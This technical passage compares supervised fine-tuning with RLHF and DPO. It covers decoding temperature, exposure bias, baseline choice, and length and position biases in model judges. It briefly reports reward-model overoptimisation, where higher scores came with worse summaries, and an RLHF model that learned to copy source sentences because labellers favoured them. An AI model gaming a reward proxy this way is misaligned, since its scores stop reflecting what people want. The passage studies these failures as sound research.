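A model that fits the data perfectly gives each good wording 10% and the useless line 40%. Its expected loss is 1.75 nats, the lowest possible. Every reader would prefer a model that produces the useless line only 1% of the time and divides the rest equally among the good wordings. But that model's loss is 2.92 nats, so SFT would train it back towards the useless line.

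The useless line is also the most likely answer, at 40% against 10% for each good summary. The good summaries are more likely in total, but their probability is split among six wordings. An answer's probability therefore depends on how standard its wording is as well as on how many people would give an answer of that kind. A stock phrase can be more likely than any one good answer, even when most answers are good.

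Developers can change the decoding, the rule for drawing text from the model's probabilities, without retraining the model. The usual control is the temperature $T$. The decoder divides the scores by $T$ before applying the softmax function, so a low $T$ favours likely text and $T=0$ always takes the top choice. Applying temperature to whole answers in this example gives the following results.

| How the answer is chosen | Share of useless answers |
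|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 25% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 (the fitted distribution) | 40% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 73% |
| Always taking the likeliest answer | 100% |
| Sampling from the RLHF optimum, if good answers score higher by $4\beta$ | 1% |

The last row follows from the formula for the optimal RLHF policy, which multiplies the odds of each good answer against the useless one by $e^4$, about 55. Changing the temperature can't do this, because it adjusts answers based only on their probabilities, not on whether they are good.

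Real decoders apply the temperature to one token at a time, which can change the outcome. If all six good wordings begin with "First", that word has a probability of 60% and "Title" has 40%, so a decoder that takes the top token at each step starts a good summary. The outcome also reverses if the good answers are all alike and the bad ones differ from one another, because taking the most likely answer then removes all the bad ones.

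Stiennon and colleagues found both patterns in a second dataset, which used the "highlights" from CNN and *Daily Mail* news articles as reference summaries. Their labellers gave these references an average of 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 7. T5, an earlier Google model fine-tuned on the references, scored 5.92 with summaries of almost the same length. Its decoding method favoured likely text, so its summaries may have left out faults found only in individual references. But the researchers' own 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model also favoured likely text, taking the top token at each step, and scored 5.40, slightly below the references it imitated.

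The references were compared with a low standard, the first three sentences of the article, which scored 6.23, or 5.68 after an adjustment for their greater length. The researchers suspected an error and examined 20 cases in which labellers had preferred the copied sentences by three points or more. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, often because the site had written the highlights for readers who could see the headline. In 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. A model trained on such references learns to add details that have no basis in the text.

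Filtering removes some of the weak examples. For Reddit, Stiennon and colleagues dropped duplicates, follow-up posts and summaries outside a range of 24 to 48 tokens. The filters on the summaries removed more than half of the 287,790 posts that had passed the other filters. They set the length range mainly to make later comparisons fair, but their reward model scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 lower on average, which makes the odds of being preferred about 1.6 times worse. Even after filtering, labellers gave a perfect score to only 23% of the Reddit references and 20% of the summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, which is roughly what one would expect of a model that imitates its data.

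Recent models are still sensitive to poor demonstrations. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions to mathematics problems. Training on low-quality solutions from the NuminaMath dataset lowered its accuracy from 77.8% to 74.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 37.5% to 20.4% on programming problems. Training instead on short solutions by a stronger model, whose answers the researchers had checked, raised accuracy to 82.4% and 40.3%, respectively.

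### Continuing its own text

Teacher forcing gives the model only correct contexts during training, so it never sees its own errors. Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for the resulting loss of quality.

The harm from a bad token depends mostly on whether the model recovers afterwards. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of choosing a bad token whenever the text so far is sound. If it recovers at once, a 40-token summary contains 0.4 bad tokens on average and a 400-token answer contains 4. If one bad token makes every later token bad, the averages rise to about 7 and 303. Without recovery, the number of bad tokens in short texts grows roughly with the square of the length, so a text ten times longer can contain far more than ten times as many. Stiennon and colleagues therefore expected human feedback to be especially important for long texts.

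*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), contains the best-known evidence that likelihood-trained models can go wrong on their own text. They used GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model with 762 million parameters, to continue the openings of web pages by up to 200 tokens. One of their methods was beam search, which looks for an answer with a high total probability by keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step. When continuing a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search with 32 partial texts kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling directly from the model's probabilities produced incoherent text about cattle and "Bolivian Cavalleros".

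Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase recurs, the model gives a higher probability to its recurring again. This held for most of the phrases they tried, including ones chosen at random. As a prediction about documents this may be reasonable, since a page that already contains the same line three times is quite likely to contain it a fourth time. But people rarely write such pages, and in this case the decoder produced the earlier repetitions itself.

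A wider search made the results worse. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the opening. Every further token lowers the probability of a text, so the likeliest continuation under the model can be an empty one. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance to ending at once. The empty continuation is then far likelier than any particular 200-token passage whose tokens each have a probability of one half, since such a passage has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. The token probabilities of text written by people rise and fall, while those of the repetitive text stay high throughout.

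Plain sampling fails for another reason. At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary fit badly, and although each is improbable, their combined probability is too high. The decoder eventually draws one, and the text that follows has to build on it. Holtzman and colleagues found that sampled text was less probable under the model than human text, which they took as a sign that the model creates contexts it can't easily recover from.

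Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold $p$, rescales their probabilities and samples only from them. It avoided most of the repetition and incoherence, and it needs no change to training. Like temperature, though, it depends only on probability. In the earlier example, with "nervous" at 0.6, "bored" at 0.3 and "anxious" at 0.1, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps "nervous" and "bored" and discards "anxious", which would have been a good choice.

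The best decoder also varies with the task. Holtzman and colleagues note that repetition is less of a problem in translation and summarisation, because the input leaves the model fewer choices. In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022), a German-to-English translation model received varying amounts of the source sentence, and its output became less repetitive as the beam grew wider. Searching for more probable text therefore doesn't always produce repetition. For Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and nucleus thresholds and found that very low temperatures worked best, so they used $T=0$ in their final comparisons. This made the comparisons fairer, because the SFT model used the decoding that suited it.

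Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use, contributes to poor answers. The GPT-2 results come from a small model without fine-tuning, and they mix several effects. For example, repetitive loops under beam search result as much from the search for high probability as from exposure bias.

SFT models now produce long answers, which is a reason to doubt that their errors usually compound. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base by SFT alone on worked solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, and the model then solved 95.1% of MATH500. If answers ran to 5,000 tokens and any bad token made the answer wrong, this accuracy would require fewer than about one bad token in 100,000. More plausibly, the model makes mistakes and recovers from them.

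The training data may explain why the models can recover from their own mistakes. The worked solutions came from a model that reasons at length before answering, and such reasoning often includes a wrong turn and its correction. The loss therefore covers what to write after a mistake, which an ordinary polished demonstration never contains. The models took time to learn this. Early in training, when they scored worst, they wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive approaches. Later checkpoints were more accurate, with shorter answers and less of this wandering. Exposure bias therefore depends partly on what the demonstrations contain and how long training lasts, and the long mathematical solutions may be an unusually favourable case.

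### Log probability as a judge

The three problems imply that a model's log probability should be a poor guide to human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having labellers choose the better summary in pairs written by the same model, then counting how often the chosen summary also scored higher on other measures. One measure was the log probability that an SFT model gives to each summary. Another was ROUGE, a standard score for the overlap in words and phrases between a summary and the human reference. A third was the summary's length. Choosing at random would match the labellers 50% of the time.

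| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | Reward model | SFT log probability | ROUGE | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B SFT model, Reddit | 69% | 71% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| 6.7B SFT model, Reddit | 71% | 70% | 54% | 57% | 57% |
| 6.7B RLHF model, Reddit | 60% | 62% | 47% | 50% | 56% |
| 6.7B SFT model, news | 67% | 67% | 48% | 55% | 62% |

(Here B stands for billions of parameters. The reward model and the SFT model that supplied the log probabilities both had 6.7 billion.)

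Log probability helped somewhat in predicting which of the smaller SFT model's summaries labellers would prefer, but barely helped with the larger model's. On the RLHF model's summaries it did no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time, about as often as a second labeller did. Using a larger SFT model to compute log probability did not reliably improve the predictions. The models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters gave the higher log probability to the same summary in about nine out of ten Reddit pairs.

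Length explains part of the disagreement. The longer Reddit summary had the higher log probability in only 26% to 30% of pairs, as expected, since each token adds a negative number to the total. Labellers slightly favoured longer summaries. Summaries that copied more from the post also tended to have higher log probability, perhaps because copied phrases are easy to predict. Dividing by the number of tokens would reduce the bias towards short summaries, but it wouldn't identify the more faithful of two equally long summaries.

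The drop on the RLHF model's summaries probably has a further cause, which makes it less damning than it looks. The optimal RLHF policy is the SFT model reweighted by reward. If this policy is equally likely to write two summaries, the one with the lower log probability under the SFT model must have the higher reward to make up the difference. This trade-off pushes SFT log probability and reward in opposite directions among an RLHF model's samples, even if they have no such relation in general. The figures are consistent with this, since log probability and the reward model chose the same summary 55% of the time on the larger SFT model's summaries but 45% of the time on the RLHF model's. RLHF has already used much of the information in the SFT probabilities, so little remains for telling its samples apart. This explanation doesn't apply to the weak result of 54% on the SFT model's own summaries.

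ROUGE has a related weakness, since it also measures closeness to a reference. Its agreement with labellers fell from about 57% on SFT summaries to 50% on RLHF summaries. At $T=0$ the RLHF models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the SFT models, although labellers preferred the RLHF summaries. The researchers also drew many summaries from an SFT model and kept the one that scored best on either ROUGE or the reward model. As the number of samples grew, selecting by ROUGE soon stopped improving quality, and it peaked well below the quality reached by selecting with the reward model.

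A reward model is also a proxy for what people prefer, and it stops tracking their preferences when optimised too hard. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty and trained for higher and higher scores from an earlier reward model, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then much less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. A reward model can still be optimised further than likelihood before it stops being useful.

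### Rising loss, better answers

Fine-tuning can keep improving people's ratings of a model after the loss on validation data, demonstrations kept out of training, has stopped falling. The standard advice is to stop training at that point. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow users' instructions. They trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The validation loss started to worsen after one epoch, but training for more epochs improved both the reward-model score and the ratings by human labellers. They therefore chose their final SFT models by reward-model score, which they had found to predict human preferences better than validation loss.

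A model can predict good answers less well and yet write better ones, as another version of the beach summary shows. Suppose that in held-out summaries the next word is "nervous" 60% of the time and "anxious" 40%.

| | "nervous" | "anxious" | "bored" (wrong) | Expected validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one epoch | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| After several epochs | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.24 |

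More training has made the model overconfident. Its loss is 3.0 nats whenever the author chose "anxious", and that outweighs everything it gained on "nervous". But it now writes the wrong word one time in a hundred, down from one time in five. Readers see only what the model writes, so they notice the improvement and not the overconfidence. Ouyang and colleagues don't give a cause for their result, and this is only one possible cause. If it is correct, extra epochs work somewhat like a lower temperature, and changing the decoding alone might give some of the same benefit.

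Later experiments in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, have found the same split between loss and performance that OpenAI saw. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, first by SFT on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. With more epochs of SFT, accuracy after SFT kept rising even as validation loss rose.

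Models with a high validation loss after SFT gained less from the reinforcement learning that followed. Mistral-NeMo-12B got better at mathematics through four epochs of SFT, but going beyond two epochs did not improve its accuracy after reinforcement learning. For a Qwen3 model, more epochs of SFT led to lower final accuracy, even though SFT on its own had made the model much better. In experiments with Llama-3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Validation loss predicted the final score better, and so did the chance that at least one of many sampled answers is correct.

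Both predictors reflect which alternatives a model still gives some probability. Reinforcement learning can't easily make a method more common if overtraining has made it very rare. Overconfidence therefore does almost no harm in a finished SFT model, but it does harm one that will be trained further. Ouyang and colleagues trained their models on the demonstrations for only two epochs before RLHF and chose the learning rate by validation loss, though they don't present this as a way to keep the output varied.

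*SignalReasoner* (2026) describes a similar case in a project that trained models of 3 billion parameters on the mathematics of wireless signals. During SFT, the validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose to about 0.71, while the training loss kept falling to 0.36. Starting reinforcement learning from the last checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one, so the project used an intermediate checkpoint for its experiments. The rise in validation loss was small, about 0.03, and the evidence comes from a single dataset.

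More passes through the data also helped in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, at least for models that receive no training after SFT. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for the same number of steps on either 2,500 solutions seen eight times or 20,000 solutions seen once. Repetition raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 48.0% to 61.7%, and the average reward-model score on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, from 0.93 to 1.10. Accuracy on a test of recognising false statements fell from 75.2% to 72.6%. But with 16 epochs and a high learning rate that never declined, performance dropped on most tests.

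These newer results mostly concern correct answers, which a judge of open-ended text does not always prefer. Ren and colleagues trained one model on solutions with long reasoning and another on the same solutions with the reasoning removed. The first solved 66.0% of the AIME problems and the second 17.0%, but on AlpacaEval the reward model scored the second higher, at 2.11 against 1.42. The InstructGPT observation from 2022 therefore remains the more direct evidence on how validation loss relates to human ratings, though Ouyang and colleagues report it in a few sentences, without the ratings for each epoch.

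## Which fine-tuned model is the baseline, and what does it control for?

Papers on preference training usually report a gain over "the SFT model". In the standard pipeline, this is a single model used in four ways. Preference training starts from its weights, and a frozen copy serves as the reference policy in the KL penalty or the DPO loss. Labellers compare answers it generates, and researchers compute win rates against it. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses SFT in two of these ways, as the primary baseline and as the source of the initial model for DPO.

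Preference training starts from the SFT model's weights, so before the first update the two models are identical and the win rate is 50%. Any later difference comes from the preference stage. The SFT model is also the reference policy, so the KL divergence between the two models measures how far the policy moved to obtain its gain. If the SFT model also wrote both answers in every preference pair, the gain can't come from imitating a better writer.

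In practice, the starting point, the source of the preference pairs, and the opponent in win rates are often different models. For Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues started from a public SFT version of GPT-J, but their preference pairs came from the SFT models of Stiennon and colleagues, and they computed their main win rates against summaries written by Reddit users. For dialogue they had no SFT model, so they fine-tuned the pretrained Pythia-2.8B on the chosen answers and used the result as both starting point and reference policy. They call SFT on the chosen answers Preferred-FT in both experiments, although it was the second round of fine-tuning for summaries and the first for dialogue.

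### Versions of the baseline

A preference-trained model's lead over its starting model reflects everything the preference stage added, including new prompts, new text and more training. Other baselines control for some of these.

| Baseline | Training data | What a preference method's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | Prompts with example answers, no preference data | The whole preference stage: prompts, text, extra updates and labels |
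| SFT on chosen answers | The better answer of each pair | The use of the rejected answers |
| SFT on random answers | One answer from each pair, picked by chance | The use of the labels, with similar text |
| SFT on both answers | Both answers of each pair, without the label | The use of the labels, with identical text |
| SFT on best-of-N samples | The model's own answers that a reward model scores highest | The training algorithm, with the same reward model on both sides |
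| SFT on further demonstrations | New demonstrations that cost as much as the labels | Whether the labels were the better purchase |

Comparing two baselines, SFT on preferred answers and SFT on random answers, shows how much the preference labels help when they are used only to filter the training data. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made this comparison at Cohere in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, using Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. Training on preferred answers rather than random ones improved safety results by 7.4% when 15% of the training data concerned safety, and by 12.2% when all of it did.

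SFT on best-of-N samples needs a similar control with N = 1, because training a model on its own unselected answers can also change it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most probable answers, and its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 62.7. The comparison at equal cost is for a developer with a fixed budget, and *Balancing the Budget* (2025) studies how to split such a budget between SFT and preference training.

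### Beating one baseline and matching another

Suppose DPO and SFT on the chosen answers each beat the starting model in 65% of comparisons, and each wins half of the direct comparisons between them. DPO has improved the answers, but SFT would have improved them about as much, so there is no evidence that the rejected answers or the DPO loss contributed anything. In the beach example, labellers chose the summary that mentions a first ever date. A model can learn to keep such details by imitating the chosen summaries, without seeing any that leave them out.

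Aakanksha and colleagues found results close to this pattern when they compared each trained model with the Aya model it started from, using GPT-4 as the judge. SFT on the chosen answers won 67.4% of the comparisons, and DPO applied after that SFT won 71%. SFT alone thus accounts for 17 of the 21 points above an even split. It also reduced harmful output slightly more than SFT followed by DPO, by 56.6% compared with 54.7%. DPO applied directly to the starting model won only 48%. The test used 200 prompts translated into six languages, so chance could explain part of the small gain in win rate from adding DPO to SFT.

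The starting model can also score higher than the model trained further on chosen answers. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the chosen answers of a preference dataset lowered this to 64.5, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 72.9. DPO's gain is therefore 8.4 points over SFT on chosen answers but only 2.6 over the starting model. The chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on these benchmarks. The Olmo team conjectures that, even though this teacher scores much higher than the 7B model, its answers were worse than those in the SFT data, which the model had already learned from.

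In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, the chosen answers came from weaker models. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4-Turbo's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 24.9 before training, 8.9 after SFT on the chosen answers and 26.3 after DPO. DPO therefore beat the SFT model by 17.4 points and the starting model by 1.4. A paper that reported only the SFT baseline would make DPO look far more useful than it is to someone who already has the starting model. Researchers should report both baselines and judge the method by its lead over the stronger one.

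### What has to be equal

Even with the right baseline, the two models may differ in ways that have nothing to do with preferences.

| Condition | Error if it differs |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One model has practised requests like those in the test, and the labels get the credit |
| Number of updates | Longer training, which can improve an SFT model by itself, counts as a gain from preferences |
| Learning-rate search | One method appears at its best setting, the other at an arbitrary one |
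| Answer length | The judge's taste for long or short answers counts as a difference in quality |
| Decoding temperature | One model loses because of how the decoder draws tokens, which a free change of setting could repair |
| Judge | A change of judge, or of the judge's instructions, looks like a change in the model |

A fair comparison can require different settings for each method. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) lists typical learning rates for Llama and Mistral models of $2\times10^{-5}$ for SFT and $3\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$ for DPO, with the same batch size and one epoch for each. The SFT rate is 40 to 67 times higher. SFT might barely change the model at the DPO rate, and DPO might well ruin it at the SFT rate. Each method therefore needs its own search, with about the same number of trials.

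Baselines often get less. In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues ran 22 training runs in total. They tried four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four KL targets for PPO, but for SFT on chosen answers they varied only the random seed. SFT has no $\beta$, but it does have a learning rate and a number of epochs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) takes more care with one of its baselines, which adds an SFT term on the chosen answers to the DPO loss. The paper tries five weights for that term, from 0.01 to 0.5, and uses the best, 0.03. (It picks the weight by AlpacaEval 2 score. A separate set of prompts would be cleaner, though here the error favours the baseline.)

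An SFT update processes one answer with one model, while a DPO update processes two answers with the policy and also needs their probabilities under the reference policy. The same number of updates therefore takes different amounts of computation, and a paper should state whether it equalised updates or computation. Comparisons across model families also need a common starting point. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) provides one by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the same SFT dataset before applying DPO.

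Temperature matters because preference training often concentrates probability on fewer answers, and lowering an SFT model's temperature has some of the same effect without further training. Rafailov and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that their PPO model could fall to the level of the untuned GPT-J at high temperatures, while DPO's performance dropped much less. A fair comparison uses the best temperature for each model, chosen on prompts that are not in the test set.

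### Length

If a judge likes long answers and preference training makes answers longer, the win rate rises even when the content doesn't improve. Stiennon and colleagues had to correct for this in 2020. AlpacaEval 2 does it by regression, a method that Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. In simplified form, they model the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to prompt $x$ as

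$$\sigma\big(\theta + \phi\,\ell(x) + \psi\,d(x)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's general advantage over the opponent, $\ell(x)$ for the difference in length between the two answers, and $d(x)$ for the difficulty of the prompt. After fitting the coefficients to the judge's verdicts, they set $\ell(x)$ to zero and average the predictions over all prompts. The result is the length-controlled win rate. If a model wins 60% of the time and its extra length contributes 0.3 to the sum inside $\sigma$, the controlled rate is about 53%.

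Correcting for length can change which method looks better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with SelectiveDPO, a variant that discards difficult pairs, on Llama-3-8B. SelectiveDPO has a much higher raw win rate, at 30.4% against 16.8%, but a slightly lower length-controlled win rate, at 8.9% against 9.4%. The raw rate can give answers undeserved credit for length, but the regression that corrects for this also removes credit from long answers that are better because they contain more.

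Recent studies disagree on whether model judges still favour length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between 2024 and 2026 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with votes by human experts. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, even GPT-4o from 2024. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that when one answer in a pair had been padded or cut short, three of five judges favoured length whatever the content. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, penalised filler but still rewarded more complete answers. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length, so a weak correlation there doesn't rule out a preference that appears when length is the main difference.

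The length bias may even have reversed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and counted a judge as biased if it reacted wrongly to at least 5 in 100 prompts beyond chance. All five were biased against padding, voting less often for the better of two answers when it was padded. This may not be a fault, because both answers in those pairs were correct and complete, and the better one was better because it was clearer, so padding may have made it worse. Still, we can no longer assume that a wordy model gets too much credit, and a paper should report average lengths with both kinds of win rate.

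### Other errors by the judge

Position bias is the easiest bias to remove. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels most of it. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer departs from 50% when it sees every pair in both orders. The departure ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-4.1 at 5.3. Repeating the judgement in the same order doesn't reveal the bias, since two of their judges were over 95% reliable on repetition and still strongly biased. The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, but cheaper judges may bring the problem back. In the same tests, typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text, cost 37 times less, and all eight changed verdicts after a swap.

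Random errors do a different kind of damage. If a judge errs at rate $e$ regardless of which model wrote the better answer, a true win rate $W$ appears as

$$W' = (1-e)\,W + e\,(1-W)$$

With $e = 0.17$, a win rate of 70% appears as 63%. Random errors shrink a gap between models but can't create one between equally good models, whereas a systematic bias can. The 17% is how often GPT-4.1 disagreed with the human votes on MT-Bench when Norman and colleagues left out ties, though some of those disagreements must be human errors. A judge's performance on one task is also a poor guide to its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong.

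A further bias arises when one model both labels the training pairs and judges the result, as GPT-4 did for Aakanksha and colleagues. DPO then trains the policy directly on the judge's preferences, while those preferences affect SFT only through the choice of examples. Human ratings help to check for this bias. In that project, native speakers classed 25.6% of the SFT model's answers and 30.5% of the DPO model's as harmful, compared with 11.2% and 14.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 missed about half of the harm that people saw, but it ranked the two models in the same order. The judge's prompt also affects the result. In the DPO paper, a new prompt for GPT-4 moved one win rate from 47% to 54%.

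### A baseline near zero

Pang and colleagues also provide a case in which SFT on chosen answers seems to fail completely. Their preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 pairs of answers written and rated by language models. They ran DPO on models that others had already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of conversations. They also ran SFT on the UltraFeedback answers, once on only the chosen ones and once on both the chosen and rejected ones. GPT-4.1 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.

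| Model | Llama-3-8B, controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw | Mistral-7B, controlled | Mistral-7B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat | 3.73% | 10.19% | 2.39% | 1.24% |
| SFT on chosen answers | 0.27% | 1.74% | 2.86% | 2.61% |
| SFT on both answers | 0.19% | 1.24% | 2.18% | 1.86% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 5.14% | 4.72% |

Pang and colleagues consider both kinds of SFT ineffective and suggest this is because UltraFeedback was built for preference learning. For Llama, SFT on the chosen answers won only about 14 of 805 comparisons. For Mistral, it won about 21, compared with 10 for the UltraChat model, so the chosen answers helped slightly or made no difference there. Small models so rarely beat an opponent as strong as GPT-4-Turbo that the test can hardly distinguish between them. Comparing the small models directly would be more sensitive.

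The Llama figure is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state where these SFT runs started. If they started from the UltraChat model, imitating the chosen answers lowered its score by 8 points. If they started from the pretrained model, only the DPO model had been trained on UltraChat, so the gap mixes the effect of the loss with that of the data. Tuning was also unequal, since the SFT runs followed a public recipe, whereas Pang and colleagues tried several learning rates for their own method, MixDPO.

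MixDPO's results suggest that SFT on UltraFeedback answers need not be harmful. The method applies DPO to the easy pairs and then SFT to the chosen answers of the 7,387 pairs whose ratings are closest, with a listed learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for Llama. It had the best AlpacaEval scores among the models that started from the UltraChat version of Llama-3-8B, at 14.42% controlled and 36.65% raw. The scores dropped to 3.80% and 2.61% when the researchers extended SFT to about half of the pairs, so SFT helped only in small amounts, at least under these settings.

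An informative baseline would start from the UltraChat model, with the learning rate and stopping point chosen on separate prompts. The options would include stopping before the first update, so the baseline should be no worse than the UltraChat model, apart from noise. For Llama, DPO's lead in raw win rate would then be at most about 6.6 points, instead of the 15 that the table seems to show.

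## How much has preference training added over the baseline?

Four projects between 2019 and 2023, three at OpenAI and one at Stanford University, set the expectation that preference training clearly beats SFT. They used different tasks, opponents and judges, so their headline win rates can't be read as a trend. Each also had a weakness in its baseline. Later open models come with scores for every stage of training, which show where preference training improves results and where it worsens them.

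### A 97% win rate for copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. For each task, the researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 labels and then ran PPO. They started PPO from the pretrained model and used the SFT model, fine-tuned for one epoch on human summaries, only for comparison. They also compared the results with a program that copies the first three sentences of the text.

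| Comparison | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF model beats SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| RLHF model beats the human summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences beat SFT model | 97% | 89% |
| RLHF model beats first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

The trivial program did at least as well against the SFT model as the RLHF model did. The RLHF model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, though it skipped greetings and other preambles. Copying kept its summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries by each model, 26 of the RLHF model's were accurate, compared with 8 of the SFT model's.

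Ziegler and colleagues told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. They suspected that some labellers looked mainly for copied text, which is quick to check. For Reddit posts, labellers and researchers picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

The project also trained a model in the order used today, with SFT first and then RLHF. This model copied only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but it was hardly more accurate than the SFT model. On Reddit, 11 of its 30 summaries were accurate, compared with 8 for the SFT model, and on news 20 were accurate, compared with 19. Labellers preferred the copying model to it in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons, so the 97% mostly measures how much these labellers liked copied sentences. The sampling temperature of 0.7 on Reddit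 may also have hurt the SFT model, since the next project found that temperatures near zero work best for such summaries.

### A small model that beat a larger one

Stiennon and colleagues responded to this failure by supervising the labellers much more closely. They collected labels in large batches rather than continuously during training, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed those who performed worst. The resulting dataset has 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They began RLHF from the SFT model and had labellers compare each model's summaries with those the Reddit posters wrote. Labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size.

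The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of 67% for the small RLHF model's win rate against the large SFT model. The small model's 61% win rate against the posters' summaries corresponds to a score 0.45 above theirs, and the large model's 43% corresponds to a score 0.28 below, a difference of 0.73 between the two models.

Some of the advantage came from length. RLHF summaries were longer, and labellers tended to prefer longer summaries within the 48-token limit. The researchers corrected for this by regression, much as AlpacaEval 2 later did. The correction lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's win rate against the posters' summaries by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the model's lead over the SFT model of the same size.

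The reward model probably contributed to this growth. When labellers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Still, a longer summary can contain more of the post. In separate ratings, the RLHF models scored higher than the SFT models on accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but their largest gain was in coverage of the important points. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for its SFT counterpart.

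The researchers also tried the models on news articles without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| 6.7B model | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with example news summaries in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |

The model trained with RLHF on Reddit was rated almost as highly as the model trained with SFT on news, with summaries little more than half as long. It scored 0.84 points higher than the SFT model trained on Reddit. The researchers estimated that an extra 100 characters raised the rating by 0.38 points for the SFT model and 0.87 for the RLHF model. The RLHF model's summaries were 48 characters longer, which would explain between 0.18 and 0.42 points, so at least half of the lead remains after allowing for length.

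A larger weakness is that the two methods learned from different people. The SFT model imitated summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes. The RLHF model learned from paid labellers whom the researchers had trained to apply the researchers' criteria, and the same pool of labellers then judged the results. The researchers write that a fair comparison would have required spending a similar amount of labeller time on high-quality demonstrations and fine-tuning a model on those. They considered this too expensive and left it to future work. Their experiment therefore shows that RLHF improved on imitating Reddit posters, but not that comparisons were a better use of the labellers' time than demonstrations.

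The SFT models had a proper learning-rate search, with at least seven values for each model size. But they trained for only one epoch, and the InstructGPT project later found that labellers rated its SFT models higher after further epochs. InstructGPT had about a tenth as many demonstrations, so we can't assume that the Reddit baseline would have gained as much.

### Too much optimisation

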